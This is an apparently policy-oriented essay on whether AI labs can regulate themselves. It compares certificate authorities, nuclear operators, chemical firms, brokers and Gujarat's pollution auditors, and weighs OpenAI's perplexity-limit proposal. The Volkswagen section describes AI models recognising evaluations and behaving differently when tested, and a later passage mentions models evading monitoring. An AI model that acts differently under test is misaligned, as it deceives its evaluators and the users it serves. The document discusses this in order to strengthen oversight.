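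On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from that autumn, and later set the date at 12 November. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google blamed six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Entrust's chief executive conceded in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* that the company had misread the rules and allowed customers delays that the rules did not permit (Wilkinson, 2024). In January 2025 Entrust announced the sale of its public certificate business to Sectigo (Entrust, 2025).

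Entrust may well have been right that the missing link put nobody in danger. But browser makers cannot watch an issuer's staff at work, so they have to judge it partly by how it treats the rules they can check. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, kept its place on the browsers' lists after missing a revocation deadline in March 2020 with about a million certificates still to revoke. Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations* notes that Let's Encrypt had already revoked 1.7 million and publicly reported the delay before the deadline passed.

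Google has continued to remove issuers since then.

| Issuer | Reason given | First notice | Cutoff in Chrome | What the issuer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | At least 30,000 suspect certificates and poor supervision | March 2017 | October 2018 | Sold the business |
| Entrust | Repeated failures, late revocations, unmet promises | 27 June 2024 | 12 November 2024 | Sold the business |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | A year of "concerning behavior" | 30 May 2025 | 1 August 2025 | Chrome's trust in new certificates |
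| Firmaprofesional | Used one root for websites and other services after Google required separate ones | 10 July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Now issues its web certificates through DigiCert |

The size of the issuer probably explains much of the difference in notice, but Google's methods had also changed. In the later cases, Chrome kept accepting certificates from before the cutoff until they expired, which gave site owners time to switch. The Chrome Root Program's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) also gave issuers a much vaguer account of the offence than Symantec received.

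Google stopped trusting Firmaprofesional, a Spanish issuer, for breaking one of Google's own rules, though nobody accused the company of giving a certificate to an impostor. It had ample warning. According to *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), the company twice confirmed that it intended to follow Google's policy but did not answer three other messages from Google.

### Public reports and public logs

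Browser makers expect an issuer that breaks a rule to publish an incident report, even if no outsider noticed the mistake. In the report, the issuer states how many certificates were affected, what caused the mistake and when it will fix each part. Firmaprofesional's report also has a heading for where the company "got lucky". Anyone may post questions below the report.

Some of these reports concern very small breaches. HARICA (2026), a Greek issuer, reported itself for missing a deadline in its own policy. It had copied the deadline from Google's rules and forgotten to update it after Google postponed the date. Mozilla (2024) counted 136 open incidents from January to 20 May 2024, so reporting a mistake is routine and does not by itself mark an issuer as careless. The reports also record an issuer's promises. When Entrust got into trouble in 2024, its critics could look up what it had promised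 to fix in 2020.

The second source of evidence is certificate transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates as issuers create them. Google, Let's Encrypt, Cloudflare and DigiCert each run logs, according to Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026*. A bank can search the logs for its own web address and find a certificate it never requested. When an issuer submits a certificate, the log returns a dated receipt. Google uses the receipt's date to enforce a cutoff, so an issuer can't evade it by backdating the certificate. According to the 2019 proposal, issuers had backdated certificates several times to avoid other deadlines.

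Since 2018 Chrome has refused to trust newly issued certificates that are missing from the logs, and since 15 June 2026 Google has also required issuers to log every website certificate they create. Issuers gain little by hiding a certificate, because Chrome will not trust it. In the repeated game described earlier, this corresponds to almost immediate detection.

But someone still has to read the records. Google said Symantec's failures were "trivially identifiable" from what was public or what Symantec had shared, yet they had gone on for years. Logs also record only the finished certificate, so they can't show whether an employee properly checked who was asking for it.

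### Complaints about the browser makers' power

Issuers have long objected that their votes count only when browser makers agree with them. Before the first 2017 vote, Google told issuers that if the forum did not agree, it would next "require these changes as part of a browser program". Comodo's representative asked Google to confirm that it would impose the limit "regardless of the outcome of this vote" (Alden (2017), in *Ballot 185 (Revised)*). A Chinese issuer accepted that browser makers may add demands to the shared rules, but objected to their replacing a rule after losing a vote (Zhang (2017), in *CFCA votes "NO" on Ballot 185*).

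Only a few browser makers have the power to enforce rules on certificate issuers. Seven voted in the CA/Browser Forum in 2019 and four in 2025: Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Google also issues certificates, so it sets conditions for its competitors, even though the forum's bylaws let a company vote only as either an issuer or a browser maker. According to DigiCert, Google will limit each issuer to two active roots in Chrome from September 2027. Google does not need the forum's approval for this, and an issuer it removes cannot appeal to an independent panel.

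Site owners can also suffer for an issuer's mistakes. Responding to the Symantec proposal, one site owner said that Google was hurting "innocent bystanders" and that an earlier removal had deprived him of an issuer that charged less than a tenth as much as its American competitors.

Browser makers restrain each other to some extent. They split evenly in the first 2017 vote. Google also wrote that when a single browser rejects an issuer, users often blame the browser for the error, which gives its maker a reason to wait for the others. Still, the critics are right that browser makers hold the power. If issuers had been able to hold them to the 2019 vote, issuers could have gone on selling two-year certificates. Browser makers could also use this power to impose a bad rule, and the forum could not stop them.

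### Who could refuse to deal with an AI lab?

Browser makers can punish a certificate issuer because they do not depend on any single one. When Google dropped Entrust, site owners could get an equivalent certificate from many other companies, and their visitors noticed no difference. Leading AI models are much harder to replace, since there are only a few and customers often build software around a particular one. Several other organisations have some power over the labs, but none has as much as a browser maker has over issuers.

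Cloud providers rent AI labs the computers used to train and run their models. A provider could seriously damage a lab within hours by cutting it off. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would be punishing a very large customer that it partly owns. Google also develops its own models and is unlikely to cut off its own lab. A lab with its own data centres could keep operating. And a provider can see how much computing a lab uses, but not whether the lab has run its safety tests honestly.

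Large customers can leave a lab, but each takes only its own share of sales with it. Suppose a lab has sales of $20 billion and its largest customer spends $400 million. If that customer leaves because the lab skipped a safety test, the lab loses 2 per cent of its sales. By contrast, a certificate issuer that Chrome rejects stands to lose nearly all its customers. Certera puts Chrome's share of internet users above 65 per cent, and even a site whose visitors mostly use other browsers wants to reach everyone. A lab's customers could match that pressure only by acting together, which raises its own antitrust questions. They also cannot see the models a lab uses only internally.

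An insurer is in some ways closer to a browser maker. It can refuse one lab without losing the others, and it can demand an inspection before it sells a policy, as insurers do in nuclear power. However, a rich lab can go without insurance unless a law or its customers require it. Insurers also base prices on past losses, and there is no record of losses from the kind of accident Amodei fears. The damage could exceed what an insurer could pay, so the policy would cover only part of the risk the lab creates.

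Governments come closest to having the power over AI labs that browser makers have over certificate issuers. They can demand to inspect a lab, which browser makers cannot do to an issuer, and they can ban the sale of a model nationwide. The European Commission already has the power to restrict a model in the EU. But a government's authority ends at its border, and a lab may prefer to withdraw from one market rather than change a model it sells everywhere. Governments also want the labs' products for their armies and economies. The Trump administration has been more worried about American labs going too slowly than about them breaking a safety rule.

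SAFA could copy part of this system by having labs enter a fingerprint (a short code computed from the file) of each model and test report in a public log on the day they finish it. A lab could not then rewrite a bad result or backdate a test without leaving evidence. But a model that a lab keeps for its own use would run just as well without a log entry, whereas Chrome can reject a certificate that is missing from the logs.

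SAFA could also publish a list of labs in good standing, and cloud providers, insurers and public buyers could each decide to deal only with those labs. SAFA would then need no powers of its own, just as the CA/Browser Forum has none. It would have difficulty removing one of its founders, however. Google needed nineteen months to phase out Symantec's certificates, even though every certificate could be replaced. A frontier lab could release several new models in that time.

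## Self-policing in nuclear power, chemicals and stockbroking

In the United States, private bodies have set rules of conduct for competing nuclear operators, chemical companies and stockbrokers. A nuclear operator that defied its industry's body could find it hard to get insurance, and a stockbroker could lose the right to do business. For many years, a chemical company risked little more than embarrassment. Economists have measured what happened to pollution from the chemical companies.

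### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they believed trouble at any one plant would hurt them all. Every US commercial nuclear operator has been a member from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). All of them were still members in April 2026, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

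INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years to compare it with written standards for 15 areas of its work. These standards are often stricter than the law. Many of the inspectors come from other utilities. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, to which INPO contributed a chapter, the industry expected to lend about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, on top of INPO's staff of about 375. After the visit, INPO gives the utility a written report and a single number that rates its overall performance. It then checks that the utility has fixed the problems, and monitors data from every plant between visits.

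Utilities aren't allowed to show the report or the score to outsiders, and INPO expects members not to use its information to gain a competitive advantage. People who live near a plant therefore can't find out how it scored, but engineers may admit more to visitors who won't publish what they hear.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' collective insurer, does see the reports and looks for problems that could make a plant uninsurable. If a utility ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. It had not done this as of 2007, but it warned that suspension would limit the utility's ability to get insurance.

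The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, has much stronger powers. It sorts reactors into five performance categories, and a reactor in the lowest must shut down. The political scientist Joseph Rees, quoted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), called the NRC INPO's "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO does not normally give the NRC its reports, though it encourages plants to let NRC staff read them on site. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice chosen to give the NRC its own assessment, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

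By INPO's account, a typical American plant in the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most had no automatic shutdowns. It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, since the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO's inspections did not prevent a serious near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO concluded that weaknesses in the plant's safety culture had contributed, and it made every American plant study the case.

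Nuclear operators also had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, or some $1.2 million for each of the country's roughly 95 reactors. It would pay for itself by preventing one shutdown per reactor every eight or nine years. Some AI safety work, such as keeping agents from deleting customers' files, also helps sales, but testing whether a stranger could use a model to build a weapon helps them much less.

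The operators also competed little with one another. For most of INPO's history, utilities generally sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by regulators, so a plant manager in Georgia lost nothing by helping one in Illinois run a reactor better. Utilities now compete in some places and still share safety information, although INPO excludes power-market data. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and if they copied INPO's inspection teams, each would have to let a competitor's engineers examine its unreleased models.

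In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager draw four lessons for AI from nuclear power and four from aviation. They conclude that voluntary industry schemes can play an important part in governing frontier AI because they can apply the labs' own expertise and resources to new risks. They make five recommendations to consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum and two to national regulators. Their examples are good evidence that a private body can add to a regulator's work, but much weaker evidence about a private body working alone, because in both industries a government agency can stop a company from operating.

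### Responsible Care and the missing penalty

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the chemical industry rose from 40 to 58 per cent. In industry polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In 1989 the main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

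Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox point out that the codes specified what a company should do but not what it should achieve. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress annually, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for persistently ignoring the codes but never did.

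King and Lenox tested Responsible Care using a federal register in which factories must report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry. Member companies tended to be larger and better known than non-members, but also dirtier for their size and line of business.

From 1990 to 1996 members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. They also found that after the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage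 points for non-members and about 2 for members.

Membership may have been what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Careful and careless companies looked alike from outside, and a company in trouble could say it had followed accepted practice. A more innocent possibility is that members reported their emissions more fully than other companies did, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

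The effect of joining Responsible Care is hard to measure because companies choose whether to join. A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution might join to get help, and would then pollute more than others for reasons unrelated to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain a way around this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early working paper. If local regulators put pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, Dow becomes more likely to join Responsible Care, but that pressure does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Researchers can therefore use pressure on a company's other plants to help estimate how membership affects a plant's emissions. The method assumes that Dow does not transfer cleaner technology between the plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically, but it is a strong one.

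The published version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of cuts.

The same two economists found better results for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 per cent reduction. A different method gave only 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme. One plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion damages a company's own equipment and injures its own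 workers, while much of its pollution drifts away to other people. If that is right, labs will follow SAFA's rules most faithfully where a failure would hurt the lab itself.

### What compulsory audits changed

From 2005 the association required members to be certified by accredited outside auditors. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared how emissions changed at members' plants and at other chemical plants once certification began, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for the number and severity of accidents, and also found no significant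 effect.

| Study | Sample | What the study tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Membership and emissions | Slower improvement, or no clear difference |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership and pollution | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership and accidents | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |
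| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification and emissions | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification and accidents | No significant effect |

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a preliminary draft of the emissions study, explains that certification required a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not set a level of emissions. A company with modest goals and orderly records could pass, so the auditors were checking the wrong thing if the aim was cleaner air.

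By then the programme also had less to add, because laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. But audits of this kind can be useful. The draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones.

The White House accord looks a lot like Responsible Care after 2005. Its four layers of control include an outside audit, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk. The six companies could meet every deadline the task force set in December, and their auditors could approve every system, without any model becoming safer.

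### The law behind FINRA

FINRA, the model for SAFA according to Stan, has powers that neither INPO nor the chemical association ever had. It took its present form in 2007, when an association of securities dealers founded in 1939 merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms.

Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one open to brokers in general. A firm that leaves must give up most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and can amend the rules itself. FINRA's staff can demand a member's records and question its employees, and refusing to cooperate is itself an offence. FINRA can fine a firm, expel it, or bar a person from the industry. A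 firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

In June 2021 FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to that time, fining the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordering it to pay customers about $12.6 million more. In March 2025 it fined Robinhood another $26 million and ordered $3.75 million in restitution. The second penalty came to roughly 1 per cent of Robinhood's 2024 revenue of about $2.95 billion. At the same rate, a lab with annual sales of $20 billion would pay $200 million, and it might well accept that to release a model three months early. Expulsion is a more serious threat, but FINRA rarely uses it against a large firm.

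Some critics think FINRA is too lenient. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Many who lost their jobs over misconduct were working in the industry again within a year. FINRA has also missed large frauds. A review for its board in 2009 found that its predecessor had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud several years before it collapsed. Examiners had the power to demand the firm's records but failed to follow up on the warnings.

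Others object that FINRA has too much power for a private company. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in 2015 that it was no longer really a self-regulator, since it answered neither to the industry nor properly to the public. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The majority thought a private body probably could not force a company out of business on its own authority. If Congress ever made SAFA membership compulsory, it would face the same difficulty and would probably have to let an agency review SAFA's decisions.

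The table compares the three schemes with what journalists have reported about SAFA.

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Yes, but insurance may be hard to get | Yes | Hardly, if it deals with the public | Yes |
| Who checks members? | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Mostly the company itself | FINRA's examiners | Outside auditors, and perhaps SAFA |
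| Strongest penalty | Suspension | Expulsion, never used | Expulsion from the industry | Not announced |
| Government role | The NRC can shut a plant | Separate pollution laws | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | No oversight planned |

As currently planned, SAFA resembles the early Responsible Care more than FINRA. Its founders can't give themselves FINRA's legal powers, but they could copy part of INPO's arrangement without waiting for Congress. For example, each lab could agree when it joins that SAFA will send its findings to a regulator if the lab refuses to fix a serious problem. In Europe that regulator could be the Commission, which already has the power to act on such findings. In the United States, CAISI could receive them but has no comparable power.

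### How much the disasters explain

Frightened companies may behave well for a while regardless of the rules their association writes. Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, finds that such codes emerged only in industries that the public saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) observe that industries often start voluntary programmes after an environmental disaster. Congress passed the laws behind brokers' self-regulation in the 1930s, after the crash of 1929. So INPO's good record might owe more to the memory of Three Mile Island than to its inspections.

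But a disaster can't be the whole explanation, because the chemical industry adopted the weaker scheme after a worse disaster. Bhopal killed thousands of people, while Three Mile Island killed nobody outright. The chemical companies also expected stricter laws, which were later passed.

A better explanation is that the two industries faced different kinds of threat. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that when self-regulation fails, the consequences often fall on the whole industry rather than on the firm responsible. A new pollution law would have bound every chemical company, however clean, so each could leave the expensive work to the others and hope that the law never came. The NRC, however, could close a single badly run plant, so a nuclear operator could not protect itself by relying on other operators to behave well.

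AI labs face both kinds of threat. Amodei's proposed law would bind all the frontier labs, so the prospect gives each lab only a weak reason to spend more on safety than its rivals. The European Commission can already act against a single lab. The American government has sent mixed messages, since Trump threatened to punish labs for slowing down and his task force later warned them to take responsibility for incidents.

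King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective schemes discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often also use outside checks. The chemical industry's experience after 2005 suggests that outside checks achieve little if companies that perform badly face no consequences, but three industries are too few to prove this. INPO also had only 27 members in 2007, which competed little and saved money by avoiding shutdowns, and any of these advantages could explain part of its success.

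Nuclear power may soon provide another test. Several start-ups planning new kinds of reactor are hesitating to join INPO. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026, Camacho reports. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet understand how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and says that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If SAFA earned a similar reputation, a government might use it as a reason to watch the labs less closely, and SAFA would then find it harder to make a reluctant member fix a problem.

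## Can safety practices be measured and audited?

An inspector at a nuclear plant can count emergency shutdowns. A Wi-Fi tester can connect two devices from different makers and measure how fast data passes between them. If the devices do not connect, at least one of them breaks the specification, and the makers can repeat the test until they find out which.

It is much harder to test whether an AI model is safe to release. The Frontier Model Forum describes one of the better methods, a threat simulation. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many succeed. Suppose 10 per cent would succeed alone and 20 per cent with the model. With 50 people in each group, the testers would expect five successes against ten, a difference that could easily be due to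 chance. They would need about 200 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and the result would cover only one kind of attack and one version of the model.

A model is clearly dangerous if it helps the novices succeed, but if it doesn't, the testers may just have asked it the wrong questions. This matters because the labs' safety frameworks take effect when a model reaches a dangerous capability, which someone has to detect. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI safety, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

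### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure that any lab can calculate. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on the labs to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

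Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

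Suppose a model has read the word "The" and the sentence continues "dog barked all night".

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| barked | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| all | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| night | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The average loss is 0.80, so the perplexity is about 2.24. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

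OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of their training data. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexities are calculated from them using the formula.

| Model or range | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
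| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Under the proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. According to thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman presented this as a way to carry out the accord, in which the companies agreed to establish standards. The post also quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power, since much of the recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

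Labs could reach these limits quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the labs set a limit of 0.70 when their best model was at 0.76, they would reach it in almost three years at the old pace and in less than five months at the new one. Some of the acceleration could be a measurement quirk, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, because OpenAI's test uses little text.

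A lab can calculate its models' loss to two decimal places, but nobody has proposed a comparable measure of how well it can monitor them. So although the labs would know exactly when to stop, they would have to argue about when they could resume.

### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve, something labs rarely share, but he described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

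Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable because it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Labs then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on an overall capability index that Anthropic uses. The table combines figures from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary of his post, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

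| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Close to GPT-4o's | 149 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan works for a competitor, but OpenAI's published losses support him on this point. thezvi notes that these losses differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models came out almost three years apart.

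A limit on perplexity could still slow progress considerably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that open models with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading labs are similar, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit could at most halve the pace, so that a year's progress would take two years. Amodei thought that even one or two additional years would greatly reduce the danger. But labs that could no longer improve their pretraining would presumably work harder on everything else.

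Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. Labs normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one. He argues that a lab could change its training to raise the loss without making the model less capable, and that this would cost almost nothing. How a model divides text into tokens also affects the result. The model in the example gave the phrase a probability of 0.04. If it had divided the phrase into two long tokens instead of four short ones, with the same total probability, its average loss per token would have been 1.61 instead of 0.80.

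An auditor could correct for that trick by dividing the loss by the number of characters. It would be harder to catch a lab that left some code out of pretraining and taught it to the model later. Each lab also measures loss on its own codebase, so a loss of 0.75 at OpenAI doesn't mean the same thing as a loss of 0.75 at Anthropic. An independent body could keep a secret set of test text and run every lab's models on it, but the labs would have to give that body access to unfinished models.

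Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns its rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another concern from Kaplan's post, that labs held at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train and might then advance very quickly once it was lifted.

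He suggests tracking three things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures track what people fear more closely, but all are harder to calculate than loss.

OpenAI had already allowed for other measurements, so the two companies' positions are close. Pachocki still wanted a limit after Kaplan's reply. "We must establish a stopping point," he said in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December. It is less clear who would check the measurements. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either of OpenAI's essays, whereas Kaplan mentions evaluators embedded in the labs. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". An evaluator with access to the company's training records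 could have confirmed this.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

A company can also pass an accurate test without meeting the test's purpose. US rules limited Volkswagen's diesel cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

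Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed under the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted the truth in September 2015. It had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and the scandal cost it more than $30 billion.

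Volkswagen's cars passed their laboratory tests every time, so more of those tests would not have exposed the cheating. The researchers exposed it by measuring the same cars on the road, where the software did not detect a test.

An AI model could behave differently when tested even if nobody at the lab intended it to. A model that recognises a test might refuse to write an attack program for the testers and still write one for a customer. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. The best models have become far more capable since then.

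A lab could also train its model on the test. If SAFA published a list of 1,000 dangerous requests, a lab could train its model to refuse all of them but still answer the same requests when reworded. SAFA could keep part of each test secret and replace that part often. It could also let evaluators examine records of how people use a model, much as the researchers tested the cars on the road, although customers' privacy would limit what evaluators could see.

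### Who chose and paid the auditors in Gujarat

Auditors have to be willing to report what they find. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where plants with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, whose report went to the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly chose 233 for the new system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

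- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The repeated measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

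Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. This was not just because the new system attracted more honest people, since some of the same auditors were still reporting false readings for plants under the old system. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

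The experiment introduced the changes together, so its results don't show exactly how much each one contributed. It also took place in a state whose regulator could close a plant. More truthful reports might have had much less effect if nobody had been able to act on them.

### Auditors under the accord

The accord's arrangement is close to the old system in Gujarat, because each company brings in its own outside auditor.

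| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | The AI company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The AI company |
| Who repeats the measurements? | Nobody, as a rule | Independent engineers | Nobody announced |
| Who can act on a bad report? | The state regulator | The state regulator | A committee of the company's board |

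An auditor of frontier labs may be under even more pressure than one in Gujarat. Only a few organisations can test the most advanced models, and a firm with three labs as clients could lose a third of its income by failing one of them. The labs have more to lose from a scandal than a dye factory does, and an auditor with other business might value its reputation more than any single client. But the accord does not protect an auditor that reports problems.

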